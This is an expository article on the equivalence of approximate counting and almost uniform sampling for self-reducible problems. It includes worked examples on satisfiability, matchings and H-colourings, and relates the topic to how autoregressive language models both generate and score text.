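# Sampling and counting for self-reducible problems, and why an autoregressive language model can both generate and score text

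## Three tasks: drawing a sample, computing a probability, counting solutions

In theoretical computer science, sampling and counting are two tasks on a finite set that a short description picks out of a much larger space. Sampling means drawing one member of the set at random, and counting means finding how many members there are. In *Random generation of combinatorial structures from a uniform distribution*, Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani (1986) proved that for a wide class of problems, called self-reducible, an efficient algorithm for either task yields one for the other, provided a small error is acceptable in both. A problem is self-reducible if fixing the first piece of a solution leaves a smaller instance of the same problem. An algorithm is efficient if it runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input.

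Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, similarly combine two abilities. A model that writes text piece by piece can also compute the probability that it would produce exactly a given text, even one somebody else wrote. Many other random processes are easy to run but offer no practical way to compute the probability of a given output.

### Deciding, counting and sampling

Take a small logical formula in two variables, each of which is either true or false:

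(x₁ and not x₂) or (x₁ and x₂) or (not x₂)

The formula comes from *Lecture 11* (Rubinfeld and Dour, 2026), notes for a course on randomness and computation. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the four possible assignments are 00, 01, 10 and 11, and all except 01 make the formula true. The formula is the instance, and {00, 10, 11} is its solution set. In general, the solution set of an instance x contains every string y that solves x, and a fast procedure can check whether a proposed y is a solution.

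In *Counting, Sampling and Integrating*, Jerrum (2003) points out that every structure of this kind has three associated problems. Deciding means determining whether the solution set has any members (here, it does). Counting means finding its size (here, 3). Sampling means drawing a member at random with equal probability, so 00, 10 and 11 should each appear a third of the time. We can solve all three by hand for two variables by listing the possibilities, but 300 variables have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ assignments, which is far too many to list.

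The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains every function that counts, for a given input, the strings that pass a polynomial-time check. A problem is #P-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every function in #P. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for a #P-hard problem, and few complexity theorists expect one to exist.

Counting is a subject of its own because it can be hard even when deciding whether a solution exists is easy. *The Complexity of Computing the Permanent* (Valiant, 1979) proved this kind of hardness for the permanent, a relative of the determinant of a matrix. For a matrix of zeros and ones, the permanent equals the number of perfect matchings in a bipartite graph, which is the number of ways to pair everyone in one group with someone in a second group when only certain pairs are permitted. Fast algorithms can determine whether such a pairing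 exists, but no known fast algorithm counts all of them. The table below follows a comparison by Rubinfeld and Dour. A problem is "NP-hard" if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every decision problem with quickly checkable solutions.

| Solutions | Does one exist? | Exact count | Approximate count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignments satisfying an "and" of "or" clauses | NP-hard | #P-hard | NP-hard |
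| Assignments satisfying an "or" of "and" terms (as in the example) | polynomial time | #P-hard | polynomial time, with randomness |
| Perfect matchings in a bipartite graph | polynomial time | #P-hard | polynomial time, with randomness |
| Spanning trees (sets of edges that connect a graph without loops) | polynomial time | polynomial time | polynomial time |

In these four rows, approximate counting is easy exactly when deciding is easy, but this does not hold for every problem. Deciding whether a graph has an independent set (a set of vertices with no edge between any two of them) is trivial, because the empty set always qualifies. Yet approximating the number of independent sets is intractable under standard assumptions, even in graphs where no vertex has more than a fixed number of neighbours.

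### How much error, and of what kind

Exact counting is often infeasible, so we need a definition of a good approximation. An approximate counter is a randomised algorithm that takes an instance x and an error tolerance ε, and returns a number within a factor 1 + ε of the true count with probability at least 3/4. If its running time is polynomial in the length of x and in 1/ε, as we require here, it is called a fully polynomial randomised approximation scheme (FPRAS). The probability of 3/4 can be raised by running the algorithm several times and taking the median of the answers, since the chance of failure falls exponentially with the number of runs (Oveis Gharan, 2024, *Equivalence of Counting and Sampling*).

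The error is measured as a factor rather than a difference because counts range over many orders of magnitude. Suppose a formula in 100 variables has 2⁵⁰ satisfying assignments. That is about 10⁻¹⁵ of all 2¹⁰⁰ assignments, so an algorithm that always answers "zero" is useless even though its error is a negligible share of the whole space. Measuring error as a factor rules this answer out, since no factor turns zero into 2⁵⁰. An approximate counter can therefore distinguish an empty solution set from one with a single member, which is why approximate counting is NP-hard in the first row of the table. Errors measured as factors also stay manageable when estimates are multiplied. If ten estimates are each within one per cent of the true value, their product is within about ten and a half per cent.

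An almost uniform sampler is a randomised algorithm that takes an instance x and a tolerance δ, and returns a solution whose distribution lies within total variation distance δ of the uniform distribution on the solution set. (The literature's name is "fully polynomial almost uniform sampler", or FPAUS.) The total variation distance between two distributions μ and ν is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event. It also equals half the sum of the differences on single strings:

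TV(μ, ν) = max over events A of |μ(A) − ν(A)| = ½ Σ |μ(y) − ν(y)|

If a sampler for the small formula returns 00 with probability 0.30 and the other two solutions with probability 0.35 each, its distance from uniform is ½(0.033 + 0.017 + 0.017), or about 0.033. The word "almost" is needed here because an algorithm that flips at most r fair coins can only produce probabilities that are multiples of 1/2ʳ, and 1/3 is never one of them.

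Total variation distance suits sampling because people use samples as input to another procedure, such as a test, a simulation or an average. Replacing perfect draws with the sampler's draws changes the probability of any yes-or-no outcome of that procedure by at most δ per draw. Unless δ is tiny, however, the distance does not control the probability of any single string. For example, if there are 2¹⁰⁰ solutions, a sampler that never returns one per cent of them and is uniform on the rest is within 0.01 of uniform. Yet it gives probability zero to more than 2⁹³ strings that should be as likely as the others. Oveis Gharan likewise warns that closeness in total variation is informative about probable events, which individual strings in a huge space are not.

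Delannoy and Meel use a stricter definition, under which each solution must appear with probability within a factor 1 + ε of one over the number of solutions. The two definitions are closer than they look. An approximate counter may take time polynomial in 1/ε, so an extra decimal digit of accuracy can multiply its running time, but an almost uniform sampler must run in time polynomial in log(1/δ), so an extra digit adds little time. A user can therefore set δ below ε divided by the number of candidate strings, which gives every solution nearly the right probability. The difference between the definitions matters when δ cannot be made that small.

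### Generators and evaluators

Counting and sampling start from a description of a solution set. Machine learning more often starts from a distribution to imitate, known only through samples. *On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions* (Kearns, Mansour and colleagues, 1994) studied this setting and distinguished two things a learner might aim to produce. Let D be a distribution over strings of n bits.

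- A generator for D is a circuit that takes a string of truly random bits and returns a string with distribution D.
- An evaluator for D is a circuit that takes a string y and returns the number D(y), the probability of y under D.

The generator and the evaluator must both be circuits of polynomial size. The generator produces new examples, and the evaluator computes the probability of a given example. Kearns and colleagues describe the generator as usually the less demanding of the two, and they give distributions that have polynomial-size generators but, under standard assumptions, no polynomial-size evaluators.

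A learned circuit will rarely be perfect, so the definition needs a measure of error, and the one they chose is KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler):

KL(D ‖ D̂) = Σ D(y) ln( D(y) / D̂(y) )

Here D is the target and D̂ the learned distribution. The sum is the average, over draws from the target, of the logarithm of the ratio between the true probability and the learned one. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat. Kearns and colleagues use bits, so their divergence is the number of extra bits per draw needed to encode draws from D with a code designed for D̂. One bit is about 0.69 nats. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions agree, and swapping them generally changes its value. For the lopsided sampler above, with the uniform distribution as target, the divergence is about 0.0026 nats.

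KL divergence is a stricter standard than total variation distance because it penalizes omissions more heavily. A small KL divergence implies a small total variation distance, since the distance is at most the square root of half the divergence in nats, but the converse is false. The sampler that leaves out one per cent of the solutions is within 0.01 of uniform in total variation, but its KL divergence from the uniform target is infinite because it gives probability zero to strings that the target produces.

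The same standard applies to generators and evaluators. A circuit G is an ε-good generator for D if KL(D ‖ G) is at most ε, where G also stands for the distribution of the circuit's output. An evaluator is ε-good if the distribution defined by its answers meets the same bound. The divergence depends on the probability of each output string, and a generator need not come with a feasible way to compute those probabilities, so it can meet the bound without anyone being able to check that it does.

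### When a probability is a count

Evaluating a probability is closely tied to counting, although it looks like a fourth task alongside deciding, counting and sampling. The connection depends on how the distribution is specified.

Under the uniform distribution on a solution set, a string has probability 0 if it is not a solution and one over the number of solutions if it is. Given the count, computing a string's probability therefore only requires checking whether it is a solution. For the small formula, 01 has probability 0 and 10 has probability 1/3. The exact probability of any one solution also determines the size of the set, which is its reciprocal. If the count is right within a factor 1 + ε, so are the probabilities.

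Many distributions are not uniform but come with known weights. Oveis Gharan sets up the general case with a nonnegative weight w(y) for each string and the probability

π(y) = w(y) / Z, where Z = Σ w(y)

Z, the sum of the weights of all strings, is called the normalising constant, or the partition function in physics. If each true variable in the small formula doubles a solution's weight, then 00, 10 and 11 have weights 1, 2 and 4, Z is 7, and the probabilities are 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. A standard example is the Ising model of a magnet, in which each of N sites points up or down, and arrangements where more neighbouring sites agree have larger weights. Computing the weight of one arrangement takes a single pass over the neighbouring pairs, but Z is a sum of 2ᴺ such weights.

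Z is a count when the weights are whole numbers. If every weight is 0 or 1, Z is the number of solutions. If some weights are larger, we can treat a string of weight 4, for example, as four labelled copies, and Z is the total number of copies. Computing a string's probability requires Z, but comparing the probabilities of two strings does not, because Z cancels in their ratio. We can tell that 11 is four times as likely as 00 without knowing Z.

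The remaining case is a distribution that comes as nothing more than a sampling circuit, a generator with r random input bits. Call each setting of those bits a seed. All 2ʳ seeds are equally likely, so

probability of y = (number of seeds for which the circuit returns y) / 2ʳ

This is again a counting problem, and it is in #P because we can check a seed by running the circuit on it. It can be as hard as any problem in that class. Suppose the circuit evaluates a formula in r variables on a random assignment and returns its truth value. The probability of "true" is then the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2ʳ, which is 3/4 for the small formula. A one-line program can sample from this two-outcome distribution, even though computing either probability exactly is #P-hard in general.

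When a distribution is defined by a solution set or a table of weights, the same count is used to compute the probability of every string, so evaluation is easy once that count is known. When it is defined by a sampling circuit, each output string requires a separate count of the seeds that produce it, and the observer never sees those seeds.

### Text

A language model works on text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. Any distribution over such sequences obeys the chain rule of probability, which writes the probability of a whole string as a product with one factor for each token:

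P(y₁ y₂ … yₙ) = P(y₁) × P(y₂ given y₁) × … × P(yₙ given y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

This chain-rule factorization is an identity and assumes nothing about language, so it also holds for the uniform distribution over the three satisfying assignments. There, the first symbol is 1 with probability 2/3, and the second is then 0 with probability 1/2, so the probability of 10 is 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. An autoregressive model is built around these factors. Given a prefix, the part of the text that is already fixed, it computes an explicit probability for every possible next token, and these probabilities add up to one. A special token marks the end of the text.

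The factorization exists for every distribution, but we have not yet shown that anyone can compute the factors. In the formula example, finding them required knowing the whole solution set. We also have not yet shown whether a fast way to draw solutions gives a fast way to count them, or the reverse.

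## Self-reducibility: solutions built from smaller instances

For a formula in two variables, the chain-rule factors are easy to find because we can list all the solutions. For larger instances, we need to reason about the solutions that begin with a given prefix without listing them. Self-reducibility makes this possible because fixing the prefix leaves a smaller instance of the same problem, so any algorithm for the problem also works on that instance. The notion goes back to Schnorr's *Optimal Algorithms for Self-Reducible Problems* (1976), and Jerrum and colleagues based their equivalence between sampling and counting on it.

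### The definition

Xu and Sato (2025), in *To CoT or To Loop?*, restate Schnorr's definition in full. A problem is self-reducible if there are three functions, all computable in polynomial time:

- g(x) is the length that every solution of x has.
- σ(x) is the length of the first piece of a solution. It is at most a constant times log |x|, where |x| is the length of the instance, and it is greater than zero whenever g(x) is.
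- ψ(x, w) turns an instance x and a first piece w into a new instance that is no longer than x.

Split a candidate solution into its first piece w and the remainder z. The functions must then satisfy

wz solves x exactly when z solves ψ(x, w)

The new instance is "smaller" because its solutions are shorter by σ(x) symbols, though its description may stay the same length. After enough steps no symbols remain, and the solution checker determines whether the empty string solves the last instance.

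Without a common length g(x), 01 might be a solution and also the beginning of another solution, 011. An algorithm that had built 01 would not know whether to stop. (Language models deal with the same difficulty through the token that marks the end of a text.)

The limit on σ(x) keeps the number of possible first pieces polynomial. A binary piece of length c log₂ |x| has |x|ᶜ possible values, so an algorithm can try them all. Without this limit, the first piece could be the entire solution and ψ would only have to check it, so the definition would exclude almost nothing. If the piece could be empty, ψ could return x unchanged forever.

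The limit on the length of ψ(x, w) matters because an algorithm may apply ψ once for each symbol of the solution. If each application doubled the length of the instance, 50 applications would multiply it by 2⁵⁰, and an algorithm that is fast relative to the length of each instance would no longer be fast relative to the length of the original.

The equivalence between wz and z is what makes the definition useful for counting. A weaker map might only preserve whether a solution exists. That would be enough to find one solution piece by piece, but the new instance could have more or fewer solutions than the prefix has completions. Under the exact condition, every solution of x belongs to exactly one first piece, so the counts add up. With R(x) for the solution set of x,

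|R(x)| = Σ |R(ψ(x, w))|, summed over all first pieces w

Two other notions have similar names. *Downward Self-Reducibility in TFNP* (Harsha, Mitropolsky and Rosen, 2022) defines a problem as *downward* self-reducible if one can solve it efficiently given solutions to strictly smaller instances, which need not be completions of a partial solution. A function is *random* self-reducible if one can compute it at any input from its values at randomly chosen inputs.

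### Formulas and matchings

For satisfiability, a solution is an assignment, g(x) is the number of variables, and the first piece is the value of the first variable. The map ψ substitutes that value into the formula. Take the formula from the previous section:

(x₁ and not x₂) or (x₁ and x₂) or (not x₂)

Setting x₁ to 0 makes the first two terms false and leaves "not x₂", which has one solution. Setting x₁ to 1 leaves "(not x₂) or x₂ or (not x₂)", which is true for both values of x₂. The total is 1 + 2 = 3, as before. If we simplify the second result to "true", we must still record that x₂ is a free variable. Otherwise we would count one solution for this branch instead of two.

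A matching in a graph is a set of edges in which no two share an endpoint. We can list the edges in some order and describe a matching by a string with 1 for each edge in the matching and 0 for every other edge. ψ deletes the first edge and, if that edge is in the matching, marks every other edge at its endpoints as unusable. The marked edges stay on the list but can only take the symbol 0, so that all solutions keep the same length.

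A longer first piece suits perfect matchings in a bipartite graph. We can write a matching by listing the partner of each vertex on one side. With n vertices on each side, naming a partner takes about log₂ n bits, which is within the limit on σ(x). The map ψ then removes the matched pair from the graph.

### The tree of prefixes

Consider the binary strings of length 4 without two adjacent ones. They are the satisfying assignments of

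(not x₁ or not x₂) and (not x₂ or not x₃) and (not x₃ or not x₄)

The four-bit strings with no two adjacent 1s describe the matchings in a path of four edges, because neighbouring edges share an endpoint. Of these 8 strings, 5 start with 0 and 3 start with 1.

The prefixes of these strings form a tree. The root is the empty prefix, each step down adds one piece (here a single symbol), and the leaves are the solutions. The number beside each prefix is its subtree mass, the number of solutions that begin with it.

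```
(empty)  8
├── 0  5
│   ├── 00  3
│   │   ├── 000  2
│   │   │   ├── 0000  1
│   │   │   └── 0001  1
│   │   └── 001  1
│   │       └── 0010  1
│   └── 01  2
│       └── 010  2
│           ├── 0100  1
│           └── 0101  1
└── 1  3
    └── 10  3
        ├── 100  2
        │   ├── 1000  1
        │   └── 1001  1
        └── 101  1
            └── 1010  1
```

The drawing leaves out the prefixes 11, 011, 0011 and 1011 and everything below them, which all have mass 0. The mass of every other prefix above the leaves is the sum of its children's masses.

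Under the uniform distribution on the solutions, each chain-rule factor is the mass of a prefix divided by the mass of the prefix one symbol shorter. For 0101, the product is 5/8 × 2/5 × 2/2 × 1/2 = 1/8. Xu and Sato state that, for any problem whose first piece is one symbol, the probability of the next symbol is proportional to the number of solutions of the smaller instance it leads to. We can therefore compute the factors by counting solutions of smaller instances. We can also use the masses to draw a solution by walking down the tree, and use random solutions to estimate the masses.

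Counting is easy in this example because the same smaller instances recur. The mass of a prefix depends only on how many symbols remain and whether the last symbol was 1. If a(n) is the number of such strings of length n, then a(n) = a(n−1) + a(n−2), since a string starts either with 0 or with 10. About a hundred additions give a(100) ≈ 9.3 × 10²⁰. In satisfiability, substitutions can produce exponentially many different formulas, and nobody knows a comparable shortcut that works for every formula.

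The example also shows that self-reducibility depends on what information an instance can include. Suppose an instance contained only the length n. The prefix 1 has three completions, 000, 001 and 010, but the instance "length 3" has five solutions, so it is not the smaller instance we need. We can fix this by letting an instance also specify that its next symbol must be 0. In the formula version, setting x₁ to 1 adds this constraint automatically, because it turns the first clause into "not x₂".

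### Pinning coordinates of a distribution

Recent work on sampling often starts from a distribution instead of a family of instances. *Parallel Sampling via Counting* (Anari, Gao and Rubinstein, 2024) considers an arbitrary distribution over sequences of n coordinates, each with q possible values. *Pinning* a set of coordinates means fixing their values and conditioning the distribution on them. The pinned distribution corresponds to the smaller instance, and the probability that the coordinates take those values corresponds to the count. If the distribution is specified by weights, the count is the total weight of the sequences that agree with the pinned values. The family contains every pinned version of the distribution by definition, so the difficulty with the format of instances does not arise.

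Under the uniform distribution on the eight strings above, pinning the first coordinate to 0 gives a mass of 5/8, which is the count at node 0 of the tree divided by 8. Pinning the third coordinate to 1 gives a mass of 2/8, from the strings 0010 and 1010. No node covers exactly these two strings, because they lie in different branches.

Fixing a prefix is a special case of fixing an arbitrary subset of the coordinates. Binary sequences of length 4 have 31 prefixes, counting the empty one and the complete strings, but there are 81 ways to fix a subset, because each coordinate can be 0, 1 or free. We can compute the probability of any such choice by adding up the matching leaves of the tree. For example, the probability that the last symbol is 1 is 3/8, from 0001, 0101 and 1001. For a long sequence, this sum can have exponentially many terms. Schnorr's definition guarantees smaller instances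 only for prefixes. Satisfiability and matchings allow any subset, because we can substitute values for variables, or decide on edges, in any order.

Anari and colleagues show that the distinction affects how fast one can sample with many processors. In their setting, an algorithm queries the probabilities of single coordinates, given pinned values for others. It can make many queries in each round, but must wait for the answers before starting the next. If it can pin only prefixes, it needs about n rounds in the worst case. Suppose, for example, that the distribution puts all its probability on one secret string chosen at random. A query that pins a wrong prefix is useless, and the algorithm can guess only a few symbols ahead, so it has to find the string a few symbols at a time.

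If the algorithm can pin any subset, n^(2/3) rounds are enough for every distribution, up to logarithmic factors. It visits the coordinates in random order and guesses all the remaining ones at once, each independently. It then checks in parallel which guesses match what one-at-a-time sampling would have produced, and keeps those before the first mismatch. Pinning randomly chosen coordinates weakens the dependence among the others on average, so the algorithm keeps many guesses. Any algorithm that makes polynomially many queries needs at least about n^(1/3) rounds on some distributions. Many autoregressive models accept only prefixes, though "any-order" models such as XLNet accept any subset.

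### A problem without an apparent self-reduction

Let H be a fixed graph, whose vertices we call colours. An H-colouring of an input graph G gives each vertex of G a colour so that neighbours in G receive colours that are neighbours in H. H may contain loops (edges from a vertex to itself), and a colour with a loop may appear on two neighbouring vertices of G. If H has k colours, each joined to all the others but not to itself, the H-colourings are the ordinary colourings of a graph with k colours. If H has two joined colours, 0 and 1, and only 0 has a loop, the vertices with colour 1 form an independent set. The eight strings above are the H-colourings of a path of four vertices for this H.

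*Counting and sampling H-colourings* (Dyer, Goldberg and Jerrum, 2002) points out that many problems of this kind lack the structure of a self-reducible problem. If we fix the colour of one vertex v in an H-colouring, each neighbour of v must take a colour adjacent to that one in H. The smaller instance would have to record this restriction, but an instance is a plain graph, which can't specify which colours a vertex may take.

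For some choices of H, we can express the restriction by changing the graph. With independent sets, we delete v if it is not in the set, and delete v and its neighbours if it is. With ordinary k-colourings, we can add k mutually joined vertices to G, which must all receive different colours, and merge v with the one that represents its colour. Adding a copy of H in the same way can fail for general H, because an H-colouring need not give the copy's vertices different colours. For example, if H is bipartite and has at least one edge, some H-colourings use only two colours on the entire copy.

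We can also change the problem to the list version, where each vertex of G has its own list of allowed colours. After fixing the colour of v, we delete v and shorten its neighbours' lists. Another variant counts *retractions*. These are H-colourings of a graph that contains a copy of H, where every vertex of the copy must keep its own colour. *The Complexity of Approximately Counting Retractions* (2018) classifies how hard they are to count approximately for every H without cycles of length 3 or 4. But an approximate counter for plain H-colourings does not accept lists or fixed colours, so it does not directly give the subtree masses.

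Dyer and colleagues proved that, even without a self-reduction, an almost uniform sampler for H-colourings yields an approximate counter for every fixed H. Their proof also covers weighted colourings. Galanis, Goldberg and Jerrum (2015) reported in *Approximately Counting H-Colourings is #BIS-Hard* that it was still unknown whether an approximate counter yields an almost uniform sampler for general H.

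They compared the difficulty of both tasks with that of #BIS, the problem of counting independent sets in bipartite graphs. Nobody has found an approximate counter for #BIS, and researchers conjecture that none exists, although the problem is probably not NP-hard. Earlier work had shown that an almost uniform sampler for H-colourings would yield an approximate counter for #BIS if H has no trivial component. A component, or connected piece, of H is trivial if all its colours are joined to each other and to themselves, or if it is a complete bipartite graph without loops. The earlier proof did not carry over to counting, for a reason that shows how a sampler can help when we cannot fix a colour ourselves.

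The proof combines two graphs, G₁ and G₂, and adds a vertex w with an edge to every vertex of both. The colour of w determines which colours the other vertices may use. In an example by Galanis and colleagues, H has five colours. One of them, on w, restricts the other vertices to a subgraph H₁ of H, and each of the remaining four restricts them to a copy of another subgraph, H₂. A random H₁-colouring of G₁ yields a random solution of the #BIS instance, and so does a random H₂-colouring of G₂. Someone with a sampler looks at the colour of w and uses whichever graph fits. Someone with a counter receives only the total. Writing #H(G) for the number of H-colourings of G, this total is

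#H(G) = #H₁(G₁) × #H₁(G₂) + 4 × #H₂(G₁) × #H₂(G₂)

and it does not reveal how large either term is. If the counter allowed us to fix the colour of w, we could obtain each term separately.

Galanis and colleagues avoided this problem by attaching many copies of an extra graph to w. They chose a graph with more colourings under one of the possible restrictions than under the others, so that one case accounts for nearly the whole total. They proved that a suitable graph always exists, but did not construct one. Approximate counting is therefore also at least as hard as #BIS for every H without trivial components. This is evidence that there is no H for which counting is much easier than sampling, but it does not provide a way to turn a counter into a sampler.

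Such a gap probably does exist for #P as a whole. Dyer and colleagues also constructed a problem in #P that has an approximate counter but, under standard assumptions, no almost uniform sampler.

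## From counts to samples: walking down the tree, and stepping back

A counter for a self-reducible problem can compute the subtree mass of any prefix, and these masses are enough to draw random solutions. If the masses are exact, a single pass from the root to a leaf draws a solution uniformly at random. Approximate masses need a correction that depends on how inaccurate they are.

### Descending with exact counts

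Let N(v) be the subtree mass of a prefix v. The algorithm starts at the root, moves from each node v to a child c with probability N(c)/N(v), and returns the leaf it reaches. On the tree of four-bit strings without adjacent ones, these probabilities are the chain-rule factors we found earlier, so 0101 comes out with probability

5/8 × 2/5 × 2/2 × 1/2 = 1/8

Each numerator cancels the next denominator, which leaves the mass of the leaf, 1, over the mass of the root, 8. The same cancellation happens on every path, so all eight strings are equally likely. If the solutions have weights, N(v) is the total weight below v, and the walk reaches the leaf y with probability w(y)/Z.

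For binary strings of length n, the descent has n steps. Each step needs only one new count, because the second child's mass is the parent's mass minus the first child's.

A fixed number of fair coins cannot produce 2/5 exactly, for the same reason as 1/3. Bellare, Goldreich and Petrank (1998), in *Uniform Generation of NP-witnesses using an NP-oracle*, deal with this by letting the algorithm fail occasionally. For example, three coin tosses give a number from 0 to 7. The numbers 0 to 4 are five equally likely outcomes, and on 5, 6 or 7 the algorithm tosses all three coins again. If it gives up after 20 rounds, it fails about three times in a billion, and when it succeeds the probabilities are exact.

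### How errors multiply

If the counter is approximate, it gives an estimate Ñ(v) of N(v) that is correct within a factor 1 + η. The descent then chooses a child c with probability Ñ(c) divided by the sum of the estimates for all the children. The numerator and the denominator can err in opposite directions, so each branch probability is correct only within a factor (1 + η)². Because the errors are multiplicative, a child with no solutions below it still gets the estimate zero, so the descent never enters a dead end.

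However, the terms no longer cancel, because the numerator at one level and the denominator at the next are now different estimates of the same mass. The errors multiply along the path. If every branch probability on a path of 100 levels is 10 per cent too high, the string at its end is about 13,800 (1.1¹⁰⁰) times too likely.

Few strings have the worst-case error, but even small errors in the estimates can make the distribution as a whole badly wrong. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example, simplified here. Every string of n letters, each a or b, is a solution. The estimates are exact for prefixes that end in b and 10 per cent too high for prefixes that end in a. The descent then chooses a with probability 1.1/2.1, or about 0.524, at every step.

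For n = 100, the string of all a's is about 105 times too likely, and the total variation distance from uniform is about 0.19. For n = 10,000, the distance is about 0.98, so the two distributions barely overlap. The distance grows because the surplus of a's is proportional to n, while random fluctuations in their number grow only with √n. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, for estimates with relative error ε, the distance in their example grows at least in proportion to ε√n until it reaches a constant.

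We can bring the output within total variation distance δ of uniform by setting the approximate counter's tolerance η well below δ/n. But the running time then grows with a power of 1/δ, which is too quick a growth for an almost uniform sampler. For δ = 2⁻ⁿ, the running time would be exponential in n.

### Accepting and rejecting

Jerrum and colleagues solved this problem with a correction at the end of the descent. The algorithm has used a known probability at each branch, so it can multiply them to obtain q(y), the exact probability that the descent produces the string y it has just drawn. Let α be a number that is no larger than q(y) for any solution y. The algorithm returns y with probability α/q(y) and otherwise reports failure. The overall probability of returning y is therefore

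q(y) × α/q(y) = α

This is the same for every solution, so the accepted strings are exactly uniform even though the counts are wrong.

Suppose, in the running example, that the counter returns 6 instead of 5 for the prefix 0 and is right everywhere else. The descent then goes to 0 with probability 6/9 and to 1 with probability 3/9. Each of the five strings that begin with 0 has probability 2/15 of being reached, and each of the three that begin with 1 has probability 1/9. With α = 1/9, the algorithm always accepts the strings that begin with 1 and accepts the others with probability 5/6. It therefore outputs each string with probability 1/9 and fails with probability 1/9.

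In a large tree we cannot search for the smallest q(y), but the bound on the errors gives a safe value for α. After n levels, q(y) is at least 1/N divided by (1 + η)²ⁿ, where N is the number of solutions. We do not know N either, but the estimate Ñ for the root is within a factor 1 + η of it. We can therefore use

α = 1 / ( Ñ × (1 + η)²ⁿ⁺¹ )

The algorithm accepts with probability N × α, which is at least 1/(1 + η)²ⁿ⁺².

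This bound shows how accurate the counts have to be. With η = 1/n, the acceptance rate stays near 1/e², or about 13 per cent, however long the strings are, because (1 + 1/n)ⁿ never exceeds e. With η fixed at 10 per cent, the bound guarantees only one acceptance in about 230 million attempts for strings of length 100. Oveis Gharan uses smaller errors. His descent builds a random matching in a graph with n vertices in at most about n² decisions, and errors below 1/n³ bring the acceptance rate to 1 minus a term of order 1/n.

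A failed attempt takes time but does not bias the result, so the algorithm can start again. For n = 100 and η = 1/n, the probability that 145 attempts all fail is below one in a billion. If they all fail, the algorithm returns an arbitrary string, which shifts the output distribution away from uniform by at most that probability. Each further decimal digit of accuracy takes about 16 more attempts, so the running time grows with log(1/δ), as the definition of an almost uniform sampler requires.

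We have assumed that every estimate is within its tolerance, but a randomised counter occasionally produces one that is not. Then α may be larger than q(y) for some strings, and the algorithm returns those strings too rarely. Oveis Gharan runs the counter with a failure probability of at most δ/(10n²) per call, so that all the estimates in a run are within tolerance with probability at least 1 − δ/2.

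### Uniform solutions with an NP oracle

Nobody has an efficient approximate counter for satisfiability, but an oracle would make one possible. An NP oracle is a hypothetical subroutine that determines in one step whether a formula has a satisfying assignment. Bellare and colleagues report that the reduction by Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani samples solutions almost uniformly with an NP oracle, because a randomised counter with this oracle works except with a small probability. They also report that the reduction samples exactly uniformly with a stronger oracle, which answers questions of the form "is there a y such that every z satisfies this condition?", because that oracle allows a counter that never fails.

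Bellare and colleagues obtained exact uniformity with the NP oracle alone, and without counting. Their algorithm uses a random hash function, which assigns each possible solution of length n to one of many cells. It tries larger and larger numbers of cells until the oracle confirms that no cell contains 2n² or more solutions. It then picks a cell at random, lists the solutions in it with the oracle's help, and draws a number j between 1 and 2n². If the cell has a j-th solution, the algorithm returns it, and otherwise it fails. (If there are at most 2n² solutions in total, it lists them all and picks one.)

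Cells differ in size, but every solution has the same probability of being chosen, 1/(2n²) divided by the number of cells. The algorithm fails more often on a cell with fewer solutions, but this doesn't favour those solutions. Each attempt fails with probability at most 0.8, and repetition makes the overall failure probability as small as we like. The algorithm works for every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly, self-reducible or not. Uniform sampling is therefore no harder than NP if we allow randomness, whereas exact counting is #P-hard and probably much harder.

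### A walk that can step back

Rejection needs counts that are accurate to within about 1/n, but some methods estimate a mass only to within a factor of 2 or 1,000. *Approximate counting, uniform generation and rapidly mixing Markov chains* (Sinclair and Jerrum, 1989) replaced the one-way descent with a random walk that also moves back up the tree.

Give each edge of the tree a weight equal to the estimated mass of the prefix at its lower end. At a leaf we use the exact value, 1, since a quick check confirms that the string is a solution. Let d(v) be the sum of the weights of all edges at v, including the one that leads up. In each step the walk stays where it is with probability 1/2. Otherwise it moves along one of the edges at v, with probability proportional to the edge's weight:

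- from v to a child c with probability ½ × Ñ(c)/d(v)
- from v back to its parent with probability ½ × Ñ(v)/d(v)

The root has no parent, and the only move from a leaf, which has no children, is a step back. Without the pauses, the walk would be on even levels at even times and on odd levels at odd times, so its distribution would never converge.

Here are the probabilities for node 0 in the running example, first with the correct mass of 5 and then with the wrong estimate of 6.

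| Move from node 0 | Estimate 5 (correct) | Estimate 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Back to the root | 1/4 | 3/11 |
| Down to 00 | 3/20 | 3/22 |
| Down to 01 | 1/10 | 1/11 |

The overestimate gives the edge between the root and node 0 too much weight, so the walk moves to node 0 more often. The extra weight also makes the walk more likely to return to the root along the same edge.

This symmetry determines the stationary distribution, the long-run share of time that the walk spends at each node. Let D be the sum of d(v) over all nodes, and suppose that the walk is at each node v with probability d(v)/D. The probability that it is at v and then moves to a child c is

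d(v)/D × ½ × Ñ(c)/d(v) = ½ × Ñ(c)/D

If the walk is at each node v with probability d(v)/D, it is as likely to be at v and move down to c as to be at c and move up to v, since both moves use the same edge. This holds for every edge, so the probabilities d(v)/D do not change from one step to the next.

Every leaf has a single edge, of weight 1, so its stationary probability is 1/D. If we look at the walk after a long time and find it at a leaf, that leaf is uniformly random, however wrong the estimates higher up are. For weighted solutions, we set the weight of the last edge to w(y), which makes the leaf's stationary probability proportional to w(y). *Approximating #BIS in exp(Õ(n^(1/3))) Time* (2026) restates the walk in this weighted form and notes that errors in the counts affect only how fast the walk settles and how much time it spends at leaves.

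With exact counts, we can calculate the second quantity directly. In the running example, the edges between any two neighbouring levels have a total weight of 8. There are four such layers, and each edge counts towards d at both of its ends, so D is 4 × 8 × 2 = 64. The leaves account for 8 of this, so the walk spends 1/8 of its time at them. It spends another 1/8 at the root and 1/4 at each of the three levels between. If the estimate for node 0 is 6 instead of 5, D rises to 66 and the leaves' share falls to 8/66, still divided equally among them.

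In a tree with n levels below the root, the walk is at a leaf 1/(2n) of the time in the long run if the counts are exact, and at least 1/(2rn) of the time if each estimate is within a factor r of the truth. For errors of 10 per cent and strings of length 100, at least one observation in 220 finds the walk at a leaf, whereas the rejection method could guarantee only one acceptance in 230 million attempts.

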